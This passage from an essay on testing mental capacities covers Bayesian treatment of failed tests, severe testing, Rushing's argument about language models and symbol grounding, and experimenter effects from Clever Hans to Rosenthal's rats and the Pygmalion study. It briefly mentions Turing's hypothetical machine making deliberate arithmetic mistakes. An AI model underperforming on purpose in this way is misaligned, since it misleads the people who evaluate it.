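A test without the right display conditions is like that net, because beings with the capacity fail it along with beings that lack it. Eddington's fish expert tells the onlooker that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". The net stands for the senses and ideas that physicists use to gain knowledge, and a physicist may have good reason not to discuss what no observation could reach. This is a much weaker defence of a test of mental capacity. If "verbal ability" were defined as whatever a formal interview measures, Leon would have lacked it on the first day, but the interview would no longer show whether he could argue with his friend.

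### A worked example

Most tests are less informative than a look at a well-lit shelf but more informative than Eddington's net. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% probability that a certain animal can count. This is her prior probability, the one she holds before the test. Her test has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that an animal that can't count has a 5% chance of passing. These two figures stay the same throughout, and only the test's sensitivity, the probability that an animal that can count will pass, changes.

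If the test's sensitivity is 80% in good conditions, and 100 of 200 animals can count, then 20 of those 100 will fail, as will 95 of the 100 that can't count. So 20 of the 115 animals that fail can count, and a failure lowers the probability that an animal can count from 50% to about 17%. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21.

Now suppose the reward is a food the animals dislike, and even the ones that can count pass only 6% of the time. Then 94 of them fail, along with the same 95 that can't count. A failure leaves the probability that an animal can count at about 50% (49.7%).

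The researcher often won't know whether the conditions were adequate. If she thinks it equally likely that they were or weren't, her estimate of the sensitivity is the average of 80% and 6%, which is 43%. A failure then lowers the probability to 37.5%.

| Conditions | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 80% | 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21 | about 17% |
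| Withheld | 6% | 0.94 / 0.95 ≈ 0.99 | about 50% |
| Even odds of either | 43% | 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60 | 37.5% |

Failing to show a behaviour when the conditions for it are withheld is almost no evidence that the capacity is absent. It would take almost 150 independent failures of this kind to provide as much evidence as one failure in good conditions.

**The missing behaviour is equally worthless as evidence that the capacity is present.** People who learn that a test was unfair can easily slip from "this doesn't show that it can't" to "so it probably can". The probability in the second row is 50% only because it started at 50%. If the researcher had lowered her estimate to 17% and then learned about the food, she should go back to 50% and no higher. Any good reasons she already had for doubting that the animal could count would be just as good afterwards.

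Failing a test would be evidence of a capacity only if beings with the capacity were more likely to fail than beings without it. This can happen, as when Turing's machine makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic or super-spartans hide their pain. But interpreting a failure this way requires evidence of a motive for failing, which a poor test doesn't provide.

Doubt about the conditions weakens the evidence from a pass less than the evidence from a failure. If there is an even chance that the conditions were adequate, a pass raises the probability that the animal can count to about 90%, compared with 94% when the researcher knows they were adequate. This assumes that the unknown conditions don't also help animals that can't count, for instance by giving away the answer.

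### Blaming the animal or the test

A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. The hypothesis that an animal can count predicts that it will pass a counting test only if we also assume, for example, that it can see the objects, wants the reward and understands what to do. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. When the animal fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

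In the example with even odds, each of the four possibilities starts with a probability of 25%. After a failure, the probability that the animal can count and the conditions were adequate drops to about 7%, and the other three rise to about 31% each. So the researcher should lower her confidence in both the animal's ability and her test by almost the same amount, from 50% to about 38%, rather than blame only one of them.

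Repeating the test in the same conditions doesn't settle whether the animal can count. A second failure lowers the probability that it can to 34% and a third to 33%, and further failures barely change it. By then the researcher has practically ruled out the possibility that the animal can count and the conditions are good, but it would fail under all three remaining possibilities, including one in which it can count.

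Astronomers have blamed the auxiliary assumptions twice, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, some of them kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They worked out where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which is Brown and Key's other example. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Saying that something must be missing from the test is similar to saying that there must be another planet. It is reasonable as long as people go on to look for the missing thing and accept that they may not find it.

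Brewer argues that scientists should sometimes treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little chance of finding any, because doing so leads them to investigate their auxiliary assumptions. For instance, some geologists conclude from the lack of certain rocks that the Earth's plates did not move in its early history. Those who disagree then have to explain why such rocks wouldn't have formed or survived. This is a good reason to use the inference as a starting point for research, but it doesn't make the conclusion more probable. A wrong guess about ancient rocks harms nobody, but a school or laboratory could harm a child or an animal by acting on a provisional verdict.

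### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis "severe" if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false. Marta Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, gives the example of a runner who weighs 50 kilograms both before and after a marathon, on a scale that detects only changes of a kilogram or more. This is good evidence that the runner didn't lose more than five kilograms, but no evidence that the runner didn't lose more than half a kilogram, because the scale would have given the same reading after a loss of 600 grams.

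"This animal can't count", like "this runner lost no weight", is a claim of absence. A failed test supports it well only if an animal that could count would probably have passed. The severity of a test for such a claim is therefore its sensitivity, the chance that an animal with the ability passes, which was 80% in the good conditions and 6% in the bad ones. Premise 2 of the argument from non-display also requires high sensitivity.

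Researchers often guard against false positives much more carefully than against false negatives. As Halina explains, psychologists typically keep the chance of reporting an effect that isn't real below 5%. But an experiment can meet that standard and still have only a 6% chance of detecting a real ability, as in the second row of the table. Halina also points out that an uncontrolled variable can counteract an effect and mask it.

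Halina's own subject is whether animals understand what others see, want or intend, which psychologists call mindreading. In one experiment she cites, researchers predicted that chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor would rather reach through an opaque tunnel than a transparent one. Researchers drew many predictions like this from the hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others can see, and any of them could have failed. Sceptics answer that the animals might be following rules about visible behaviour without thinking about minds. Halina objects that the sceptics can fit any result to their theory, since they count a negative result as support and add a new rule to explain a positive one. She borrows Mayo's comparison with a man who fires at a board and then draws the target around the holes.

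The same objection applies to people who claim that a capacity is hidden. If they take every pass as proof of the capacity and every failure as proof that the test was poor, no result could count against their claim.

Halina proposes asking for independent evidence of any confound, meaning any factor that might have distorted a result. Critics of an early chimpanzee experiment suggested that low-ranking animals avoided certain food because a dominant rival had approached it, not because they knew what the rival had seen. Halina takes this seriously because researchers already knew how low-ranking chimpanzees react to dominant ones. She is less impressed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's suggestion that a barrier in a raven experiment disrupted a memory cue, because Heyes cited no studies showing that barriers affect ravens this way.

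This standard is sensible for suspected display conditions too, but it may be too strict for beings that nobody has studied much, because there will be little independent evidence about what they need. A confound that lacks support can still deserve some weight. In the worked example, even a one-in-five chance that the conditions were inadequate raises the probability after a failure from 17% to 27%.

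Halina also acknowledges that journals are reluctant to publish negative results. Her argument relies partly on how many predictions about mindreading have succeeded. If failures tend to stay unpublished, their absence from journals is weak evidence that few occurred.

### Can behaviour count for nothing?

In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Bruce Rushing (2024) argues that refusing to draw any conclusions from behaviour because tests often mislead leads to absurd results. He is responding to critics of language models who think people are too quick to see minds in machines. Their arguments, he says, rely on the rule that behaviour is evidence of a mental ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think it relevant, such as the machine having "symbol grounding", a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

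Rushing turns the rule into four conditions on a person's probabilities. Let *H* mean that a machine understands language, *E* that it passes a test of understanding, and *A* that it has symbol grounding.

1. Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*). On its own, a pass makes no difference.
2. Pr(*H* | *E*, *A*) > Pr(*H* | *A*). If the machine has grounding, a pass counts in favour of understanding.
3. Pr(*H* | not-*E*, not-*A*) < Pr(*H* | not-*A*). If it lacks grounding, a failure counts against understanding.
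4. Pr(*H* | *E*, *A*) > Pr(*H* | *E*). For a machine that passes, having grounding makes understanding more probable.

It follows that Pr(*A* | not-*E*) > Pr(*A* | *E*), so a machine that fails is more likely to have grounding than one that passes.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that among machines with grounding, 80% of those that pass and 60% of those that fail understand language. Among machines without grounding, the figures are 30% and 10%. Passing is therefore evidence of understanding in both groups. It can make no difference overall only if machines with grounding, which are more likely to understand, make up a smaller share of the passes than of the failures. If 20% of the machines that pass and 60% of those that fail have grounding, then 40% understand language in either case. But failing is then evidence of grounding. As Rushing says, a trash can would become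 more likely to have grounding because it doesn't answer our questions, and a student would become less likely to have it because they do.

Rushing thinks that a milder rule, on which behaviour is *very little* evidence, either leads to the same absurdity in most cases or requires us to believe that sophisticated behaviour is very common. This part of his argument is weaker, because grounding may be rare. Suppose that 2% of machines that pass are grounded, compared with 1% of those that fail, and that ungrounded machines practically never understand anything. Suppose also that 90% of grounded machines that pass understand language, compared with 10% of grounded machines that fail. A machine then has a 1.8% chance of understanding if it passes and a 0.1% chance if it fails. Passing barely changes the verdict, even though it is still a sign of grounding and half of all machines could pass.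 So a cautious person can hold that behaviour alone seldom settles the matter, provided they still count it as some evidence.

Rushing also rejects the cruder rule that passes prove nothing while failures prove absence. A person's probability before a test should equal the average of their probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the good conditions of the worked example, a pass has a 42.5% chance and would raise the probability to 94%, while a failure has a 57.5% chance and would lower it to 17%. The weighted average is 50%, the researcher's starting probability. So nobody can consistently believe that a test could lower their confidence but never raise it, or count passes as evidence for a capacity while giving failures no weight.

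Rushing recommends considering the different ways a behaviour might have come about and weighting each by its probability. The even-odds calculation does this for two accounts of the test conditions. He adds that surprising behaviour should also change our minds about the accounts.

### Estimating sensitivity in an unfamiliar mind

All these calculations need a figure for sensitivity. Researchers usually get one by giving the test to beings that certainly have the capacity and counting how many pass. They can do this for some tests of awareness after brain injury, since healthy volunteers can report that they are awake and following the instructions. They can't do it for pain in octopuses or counting in bees, because no group of these animals is certain to have the capacity.

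A group's pass rate alone doesn't show how many of its members can count. Suppose that 20% of the animals of some species pass the counting test, and that the false positive rate is still 5%. That pass rate would result if every animal could count and the test had a sensitivity of 20%, but also if only a fifth could count and the sensitivity were 80%.

Retesting the animals that passed might help. If every animal can count and each attempt has a 20% chance of success, about 20% of them should pass again, compared with about 65% if only a fifth can count. But this works only if failures are due to chance on each attempt. If most of the animals can count but are always too nervous to do it in a laboratory, the calm ones will keep passing and the nervous ones will keep failing, just as if only the calm ones could count.

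A more promising method is to add control tasks that make the same demands as the test except for the capacity in question. An animal might have to watch the same screen, work for the same reward and choose between the same two boxes, but pick the red one instead of the one with more dots. If it does this well just before and just after it fails at counting, poor eyesight, lack of interest and fear of the tester become unlikely explanations. In the debate that Brewer describes, the geologist Robert Stern similarly argues that if traces of moving plates survive from both an earlier and a later period, any traces from the period in between should have survived too. But something peculiar to the middle period could have destroyed them, and likewise counting dots could make some further demand, for example on memory, that picking the red box doesn't.

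Researchers can also change the conditions one at a time. If the animal starts to pass when the reward improves, they know the earlier test was insensitive, provided the animal hasn't learned to count in the meantime. If no change helps, each serious attempt makes a hidden capacity less likely. How much less depends on whether the researchers have thought of the right conditions, which is hardest to judge for the beings least like us.

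Until she has better evidence, a researcher can report a range. If she knows only that her test's sensitivity is between 6% and 80%, and the animal fails, then the probability that it can count is between 17% and 50%.

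## How much do experimenters shape the behaviour they measure?

The person who runs a test is one of the conditions a researcher can change. An experimenter effect is a change that this person causes in a subject's behaviour or in the record of it. It can make an animal seem more or less capable than it is. A tester may give away the answer to an animal that can't count, or frighten one that can count so that it fails. In the best-known case, testers gave away the answers to a horse.

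### Clever Hans

In 1904 visitors crowded into a Berlin courtyard to see a horse called Hans answer questions about arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions. In *The Body We Care For*, the philosopher Vinciane Despret (2004) describes the September day when 13 men, among them a vet, a zoo director and a circus manager, questioned Hans for hours and found no trick. Hans answered even when von Osten was away. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the group, thought the case needed more study, and his assistant Oskar Pfungst took it on.

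Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he first tested the horse with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. When he held up numerals on cards that only Hans could see, Hans got 8% of 49 trials right, compared with 98% of 42 when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans was right in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the sum.

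An animal that fails in strange conditions may just be tired or upset, so Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't. In one series the questioner was Hans's owner, von Osten. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten hadn't seen, and then 8 when von Osten knew the number. The questioner, the task and the rewards of bread and carrot were all familiar to Hans, so this failure is much better evidence than a failure in front of a stranger.

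It took some care to ensure that nobody present knew the answers. When Pfungst asked on which days of the week various dates fell, Hans got 4 out of 14 right, but the horse's keeper was standing there and knew those four days. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out either, Hans failed.

The next question was how the answer reached the horse. In Despret's version, Hans still counted when he couldn't see the questioner's face but failed when he couldn't see the questioner's body. Pfungst's own record is more mixed. Hans got some answers right and some wrong when von Osten held a slate in front of his own face. When Pfungst did the same, Hans answered correctly, but when somebody else held the slate for Pfungst, every answer was wrong. Hiding the face alone therefore did not identify the signal.

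Pfungst then hid the whole questioner with large blinders. Hans got only 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He fought to get a view of the questioner and tore at the reins when anyone tried to tie him, but distress at the blinders probably doesn't explain his failures, because he wore the same ones on the trials he passed. Von Osten had tried smaller blinders, and in a third of his trials it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. Von Osten counted these as trials in which he couldn't, and so concluded that Hans didn't need to see the questioner.

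Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed with a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped about 0.3 seconds later. None of them knew they were doing it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20, and 26 such tests gave similar results.

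Pfungst concluded that Hans could "neither read, count nor make calculations". His tests leave little doubt that Hans wasn't counting when he tapped. They are weaker evidence that Hans had no sense of number at all because, as Pfungst noticed, Hans never seemed to look at the things he was supposed to count. People had rewarded him for stopping at the right moment, and he could easily find that moment by watching them. A horse with a modest ability to tell three balls from six might also have ignored the balls. To find out whether Hans had such an ability, someone would have had to retrain him on a task in which the balls were his only cue for when to stop.

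The opposite error may also have occurred in the same investigation. Most strangers got no response from Hans, or one or two answers and then nothing. At first, only von Osten and a Mr Schillings could rely on him to answer. Once Pfungst had made friends with the horse, Hans answered him just as readily. Pfungst also noticed that the less successful questioners jerked their heads too early, too late or not at all. Hans may therefore have needed clear signals, a person he trusted, or both.

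### Bright rats and dull rats

About sixty years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal asked whether ordinary experimenters influence their animals without meaning to. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) gave psychology students rats to train in a maze. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes ("maze-bright") and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them ("maze-dull"). In fact the rats were all of the same kind, and the experimenters had assigned the labels at random.

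The original paper gives a total of 65 rats in thirteen groups of five, and Despret repeats that total. But Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, describe 12 students with five rats each, or 60 rats in all. Six students had rats labelled "bright" and six had rats labelled "dull". Each rat had ten runs a day for five days in a T-shaped maze, with food in the darker arm. The "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the "dull" ones 1.54. If the labels had made no difference, a gap that large would have come up about once in a hundred experiments (*p* = .01).

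Neither score is good, since a rat that completed every run and chose an arm at random would average five. "Dull" rats sometimes wouldn't leave the start, so the labels may have affected their willingness to run as much as their learning. The students' behaviour may explain this, since those with "bright" rats said in a questionnaire that they had been friendlier and more enthusiastic, had talked less, and had handled the animals more often and more gently.

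Other explanations are possible, because the students both ran the rats and recorded the results. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, says that a few students cheated, but mostly by prodding "dull" rats or inventing data for them, which would have narrowed the gap. Across his research programme, honest mistakes in recording and arithmetic were rare, though the more biased experimenters tended to make more of them, and in the direction they expected. Someone who didn't know the rats' labels should have recorded the results.

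The students' beliefs about a rat didn't always match its performance. One student called a rat "extremely dull" and took some pride in its being the dullest in the class. When the researchers analysed the data, they found that it had performed among the best of the "dull" rats and close to the "bright" ones. At the end of one study, Rosenthal told the students that the labels were fictitious. Those with "dull" rats congratulated him on fooling everyone else, but said that their own rats really were dull.

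There are two reasons to be careful with the maze result. The sample is effectively twelve students, because each treated five rats in their own way, and one unusually gentle student could raise all five scores. The experiment also compared only rats labelled "bright" with rats labelled "dull", so it can't show whether praise improved one group or contempt held back the other. To find out, Rosenthal and Fode would have needed a good number of students who had heard nothing about their rats.

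### How reliable is the effect?

Rosenthal's other main method used human volunteers. Experimenters showed them photographs of faces and asked how successful each person looked, on a scale from −10 to +10. Most people found the faces neutral. Half the experimenters expected an average of about +5 and half about −5, and all read out the same instructions. In three studies, with 30 experimenters and about 375 volunteers, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ones.

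Others had trouble reproducing such a clean separation. Holtz (2021), in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*, reports that Rosenthal and his colleagues obtained the effect in several slightly different settings, while T. X. Barber and other sceptics failed to replicate the original photograph study. Those failures involved faces rather than rats, so they are only indirect evidence about the maze experiment.

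The results in Rosenthal's own summary are also more mixed than his headline results. His group had run twenty studies, and he could analyse twelve of them for this kind of bias. All twelve went in the expected direction, with a median *p* value of .02. Among 36 experimenters who had little or no financial incentive, expectations accounted for about 18% of the variation in the results. But 30 others, whom the researchers had paid more or openly told to bias their subjects, tended to get the opposite of what they expected, perhaps because some of them wanted to show that they could not be bribed.

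Two small studies also found no effect. Rosenthal cites a master's thesis by Ursula Ekren in which eight experimenters gave an intelligence test to 32 people, although he wasn't sure the experimenters had absorbed the expectations she tried to give them. Another thesis, *The role of the experimenter in a concept learning task*, used "bright" and "dull" labels with eight experimenters and 64 subjects, and found no significant effect. With only eight experimenters each, both studies could easily have missed a moderate effect, so they are weak evidence that experimenters' expectations make no difference.

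It seems safe to conclude that experimenters' expectations sometimes change results, but not that they do so in any particular experiment or by any particular amount. Expectations can also develop during a study. In one of Rosenthal's experiments, accomplices posed as the first two volunteers and gave some experimenters the ratings they hoped for and others the opposite. Later volunteers, who didn't know about this, tended to give ratings in the same direction as the accomplices'. A tester who sees an animal fail early tests may therefore make it more likely to fail later ones.

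### The children who were about to spurt

Rosenthal and Jacobson wondered whether poor children did badly at school partly because their teachers expected them to. They tested the idea at a South San Francisco elementary school they called Oak School. In May 1964 the teachers gave their pupils an ordinary intelligence test disguised as the "Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly predicted sudden intellectual growth. The following autumn the researchers casually told the new teachers which children were likely to show this growth. They had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, using a table of random numbers. To avoid doing harm, they never told a teacher to expect little of a child.

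A year after the first test, the chosen children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Most of the difference came from the youngest. In first grade the chosen children gained 27.4 points and the others 12.0, and in second grade they gained 16.5 and 7.0. Rosenthal and Jacobson thought it unlikely that teachers had simply given the chosen children more time, because in classes where the chosen children gained more, the others did too. They suggested that the teachers' tone of voice, expression, touch and posture had caused the extra gains.

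The psychologist Robert L. Thorndike, an expert on mental tests, attacked the study in a 1968 review of *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, the book in which Rosenthal and Jacobson reported it at length. He thought the data were worthless, though he didn't deny that teachers' expectations might matter. One first-grade class of ordinary schoolchildren had started with an average IQ of about 31 on the reasoning part of the test, a score that would normally suggest severe intellectual disability. A few second-graders had finished with an average of about 150. Thorndike concluded that the test didn't work for children so young.

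Rosenthal replied that a bad test would be equally bad for both groups, since he had chosen the "spurters" at random. This answers the suggestion that the test favoured them, but it doesn't make the size of the effect reliable. A class average of 31 probably means that many children answered hardly any questions. Such a child could gain dozens of points by attempting a few more next time, and with only about five "spurters" in each class, one or two such jumps could greatly change their average.

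The teachers also gave the tests, so those who expected a spurt might have encouraged or helped a child during the test as well as during the year. Even if a gain was real, we can't tell from the test scores whether months of warmer teaching taught the child to reason better (a formation condition) or made the child more willing to try a puzzle (a display condition).

Later studies suggest a modest effect. Stephen Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found that false information raised scores mainly when teachers received it before they had got to know the children. It made little difference after about two weeks together, apparently because teachers trust their own observations of a child more than what a researcher tells them.

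Rosenthal and Jacobson also asked the teachers to describe their pupils. Among children who had not been predicted to spurt, the teachers described those with larger gains less favourably, especially in the low-ability classes. If this is right, showing a capacity isn't always enough to change how someone is judged. A teacher may see a child who unexpectedly starts doing well as badly adjusted instead of clever.

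### Handling and familiarity

Hans and the "spurters" may have looked abler than they were. Experimenters can also make a subject look less able, as a study of laboratory mice clearly shows. In *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing*, Kelly Gouveia and Jane Hurst (2017) tested whether mice could tell one mouse's urine from another's, which mice are known to be able to do. A mouse that meets the same scent repeatedly loses interest in it. If it then investigates a new scent more, it must have noticed the difference.

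Gouveia and Hurst varied how people picked up the mice. The traditional way is by the tail, which mice find stressful. Other mice walked into a plastic tunnel and were carried in it, or sat on an open hand. Mice lifted by the tail hardly explored the arena or investigated the scents, so they performed badly. Letting them get used to the arena beforehand helped only slightly. Mice carried in the tunnel explored readily and responded strongly to the new scent. Results for the open hand were more variable.

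The test had very low sensitivity for the first group of mice, for a reason that many laboratories wouldn't have thought to report. A researcher who saw only these results might have thought that the mice had a poor sense of smell. But handling a mouse with a tunnel gives it no information about which scent is new, so it is hard to see how this could have helped a mouse that couldn't smell the difference. The better handling must have removed an obstacle to showing an ability the mice already had.

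Children also tend to score higher on tests when they know the examiner. In *Test Procedure Bias* (1986), Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs combined 22 controlled studies in which 1,489 children took tests from either a familiar or an unfamiliar examiner. Familiarity raised scores by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, or about four points on an IQ scale. The benefit was larger for poorer children, on harder tests, and when the child had known the examiner for longer.

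Familiarity with the examiner apparently helps some children more than others, so a stranger's test may rank them incorrectly. In a second review, published in 1989, Fuchs and Fuchs found that white children did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar examiners, while Black and Hispanic children did much better with familiar ones. If a stranger tested these groups, the difference in their scores would partly reflect how each group responds to strangers, even if the examiner treated every child identically.

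The average effect of familiarity, four points, is also much smaller than the most dramatic cases suggest. Familiarity doesn't usually turn a silent child into a fluent one, and the same man questioned Leon in both interviews. The averages also don't show how familiarity works. A teacher who knows a child may put the child at ease, but may also nod at the right moment, give a second chance or interpret a mumble generously. The tunnel couldn't give the mice this kind of help, so the mouse result is easier to interpret.

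### What subjects think the test is for

Animals may respond to a tester's hands or posture without knowing that they are in an experiment, but people usually do know, and they try to work out what the experimenter wants. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that convey to a subject what the experiment is meant to show. These include rumours, the wording of the consent form, the furniture and the procedure, as well as anything the experimenter does.

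In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, Orne (1962) showed how cooperative subjects can be. When he asked acquaintances to do five press-ups as a favour, they asked why, but when he asked others to do them as part of an experiment, they asked where. He also looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of 224 sums each and said he would be back eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

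Such willingness can produce an effect even when its supposed cause is absent. Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) had people in two groups each sit alone for four hours in an ordinary lit room. One group first met a man in a white coat, signed a frightening release form, and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a "panic button". The experimenters told the other group that it was only a comparison group. The first group showed more of the disturbances that people then associated with sensory deprivation, though the room did not deprive them of sensory stimulation.

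Demand characteristics can also hide a capacity. If an interview makes a child think an adult is collecting things to hold against him, as Leon's first interview may have done, he can sensibly answer "Nope" to almost any question.

One of Orne's remedies is to describe the procedure to people who won't go through it and ask them how they would behave. If they predict the result that real subjects gave, the real subjects could have guessed it too. This doesn't prove that they did, since people can also predict that they would jump if someone stuck a pin in them. But researchers can learn from it which results a wish to cooperate might explain. The method requires subjects who can answer questions, so it can't be used with mice.

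### Is there a neutral experimenter?

Removing the experimenter as far as possible still leaves the subject in a condition that can affect the result. Rosenthal's standard of comparison was how subjects would respond if the experimenter "had been literally an automaton". Despret thinks this standard is a mistake, because a subject in front of an indifferent person, or alone with a machine, still responds to its situation, and that situation may be a bad one for the subject.

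Despret's clearest example is the psychologist Harry Harlow's work on rhesus monkeys, which he separated from their mothers and companions. She argues that his apparatus produced a "monkey-without-anyone" that had no way to show what made sense to a monkey, and that any despair it showed was what the apparatus was meant to create. She calls such animals *docile* because the set-up allows only the responses it was built to obtain. An animal is *available* when it can take an interest in what is happening and resist the experimenter's expectations. One of her examples is the supposedly dull rat that did well.

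Rosenthal thought the "bright" rats' success in his experiment was an artefact of his students' false beliefs. Despret says that the students trusted their rats, stroked and encouraged them, and so gave them the chance to become competent. She also thinks the students worked hard to make a famous professor's statement come true, just as the rats worked to live up to the students' beliefs. On her account, the rats really did become good at the maze, although the story about their breeding was false.

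She is right that nobody has shown indifference to be the natural baseline. Lifting mice by the tail was standard for decades, but that didn't make it neutral. Even the tester's sex may matter. The University of Lethbridge's *Male experimenters make female rats uneasy* reports that the experimenter's sex affected female rats, and notes that published animal studies often don't say who did the testing. One of the researchers suggested averaging over several tests, and another hoped that robots might remove the problem. Robots would make the conditions more uniform, but a rat might be uneasy with a robot too. In comparisons of apes with children, the tester is usually human, and humans are more familiar to children than to apes.

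Despret's account of the rats is less secure. They might have learned better because gentle handling calmed them, as it presumably did with the mice. But biased scoring or harsh treatment of the "dull" group could also account for some of the difference. Trust is only one possible explanation, and Rosenthal and Fode didn't test it separately. It is also unclear whether Despret means that the students' trust allowed the rats to show an ability they already had or helped them acquire one, because she prefers to speak of trust transforming both student and rat.

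A methodologist has a strong reply to Despret. Interest and trust produce false results as well as true ones, so researchers use *blinding*, keeping the people in an experiment ignorant of facts that might bias them. Despret quotes Pfungst's remark that questioners who "did not anticipate success" failed with the horse Hans, and she takes it as a sign that his feats depended on trust and interest. But confident questioners also tensed up and relaxed at the right moment, so their trust improved Hans's score by giving him a clearer signal, without making him any better at arithmetic.

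Despret could answer that she never claimed Hans could count. She is more interested in his skill at reading human bodies, and even suggests that he trained his questioners. Pfungst saw people trace a small ellipse with the head when they only thought of zero. In front of Hans they shook their heads, as Hans himself did to indicate zero, and they may have picked this up from him. This is plausible, and reading tiny movements is certainly a capacity. But testing whether Hans could add still requires preventing him from reading his questioners' movements.

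The two sides disagree less about method than they seem to, because a tester can be warm without knowing the answer. Pfungst made friends with Hans and then asked him questions whose answers he didn't know. Similarly, someone who knows and likes a child can give the test while a stranger scores the recording. Despret's own idea of resistance also supports blinding, since a being that thinks for itself should sometimes be able to contradict the tester's expectations.

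### Answers and occasions

A tester can help a subject pass in two ways. A tester *supplies the answer* when the subject's correct response depends on information from the tester about which response is correct, as it did with von Osten's head movements. The result is a false positive. A tester *supplies the occasion* when the subject gets a reason, an opportunity or enough security to respond, without being told which response is correct. The mouse tunnel did this, and so did Gregory and the potato chips in Leon's second interview. Here the tester has removed the cause of a false negative.

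A subject may succeed with one tester and fail with another either because the first tester gives away the answer or because the subject needs that tester's company to perform well. The tester's kindness or confidence doesn't show which explanation is right, since a kind person can do both. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the trusted tester but withholding the answer from that person. For example, a helper could ask a child about a picture that the helper hasn't seen. The child's score should fall to the level of guessing if the child was relying on the helper for the answer, but stay high if the child needed only the helper's company.

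Despret's remark about trust suggests that testers who know they don't know the answer may become hesitant, and that a nervous subject might notice. The solution is to mislead the testers on some trials, so that they are wrong but as confident as ever. Researchers later used this design to test facilitated communication, a method in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard. Suppose the helper sees a picture of a dog and believes that the child at the keyboard has seen it too, when the child has really seen a boat. If the child answers "dog", the answer came from the helper, and if the child answers "boat", it didn't.

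The predictions for the simplest cases are as follows.

| Tester | Subject who needs the answer | Subject who needs the occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, knows the right answer | Passes | Passes |
| Trusted, doesn't know the answer | Does no better than guessing | Passes |
| Trusted, believes a wrong answer | Gives the tester's wrong answer | Passes |
| Unfamiliar, doesn't know the answer | Does no better than guessing | Fails, or does much worse |

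Hans fits the middle column. With von Osten, his most familiar questioner, he did well on the cards von Osten had seen and badly on the others. With Pfungst, he tapped 20 instead of 13 because Pfungst stayed bent over. The conditions would have let even a shy horse show that it could count, but Hans still gave whatever number the questioner's body indicated.

Real subjects may not fit neatly into one column. A child who can read a little might use the helper's hints for the harder words, and would then do worse with an ignorant helper but still better than chance. A polite child may also say "dog" because the adult expects it, despite having seen a boat. Trials with a tester who is ignorant rather than misinformed are therefore still worth running, because they give the child no wrong answer to defer to.

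Nobody the subject can see or hear should know the answer, as Pfungst learned from the keeper who knew the calendar. A tester who repeats the question only after mistakes, or smiles only after successes, can gradually give away the answer, so experimenters need to decide in advance when to repeat questions and reward answers.

The rat experiment could also have used this design. Rosenthal and Fode could have told some students that their rats were bright, some that theirs were dull and some nothing, and let them all handle the rats as they liked between runs. During each run, a machine could have hidden the students from the rats and recorded which arm each rat chose. If the "bright" rats still did better, the students could not have caused it by signalling at the fork in the maze or scoring generously. Comparing both groups with the third would show whether the students' high expectations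 had helped the rats or their low expectations had held them back.

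## What happened when animals were given better tests?

When an animal fails a test, researchers can change whatever they think got in its way and test it again, as Robins did with Leon. Retests like this have contradicted several well-known claims that a species lacks some ability. Other such claims have held up so far, though psychologists still argue about which ones have, especially for chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives.

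### Gibbons, elephants and dogs

In a common test for apes and monkeys, an experimenter ties food to a string and leaves only the near end of the string within reach. Gibbons did badly in early versions, in which the string lay on a flat surface, so they seemed less intelligent than other apes. Benjamin Beck, in *A Study of Problem Solving by Gibbons* (1967), attributed the failures to their hands. Gibbons swing from branches, and their long, hooked fingers and short thumbs are poor at picking a thin string off a floor. When Beck raised the strings, the gibbons soon pulled in the food. The raised strings were easier to grasp, but the gibbons still had to understand that pulling them would bring the food closer.

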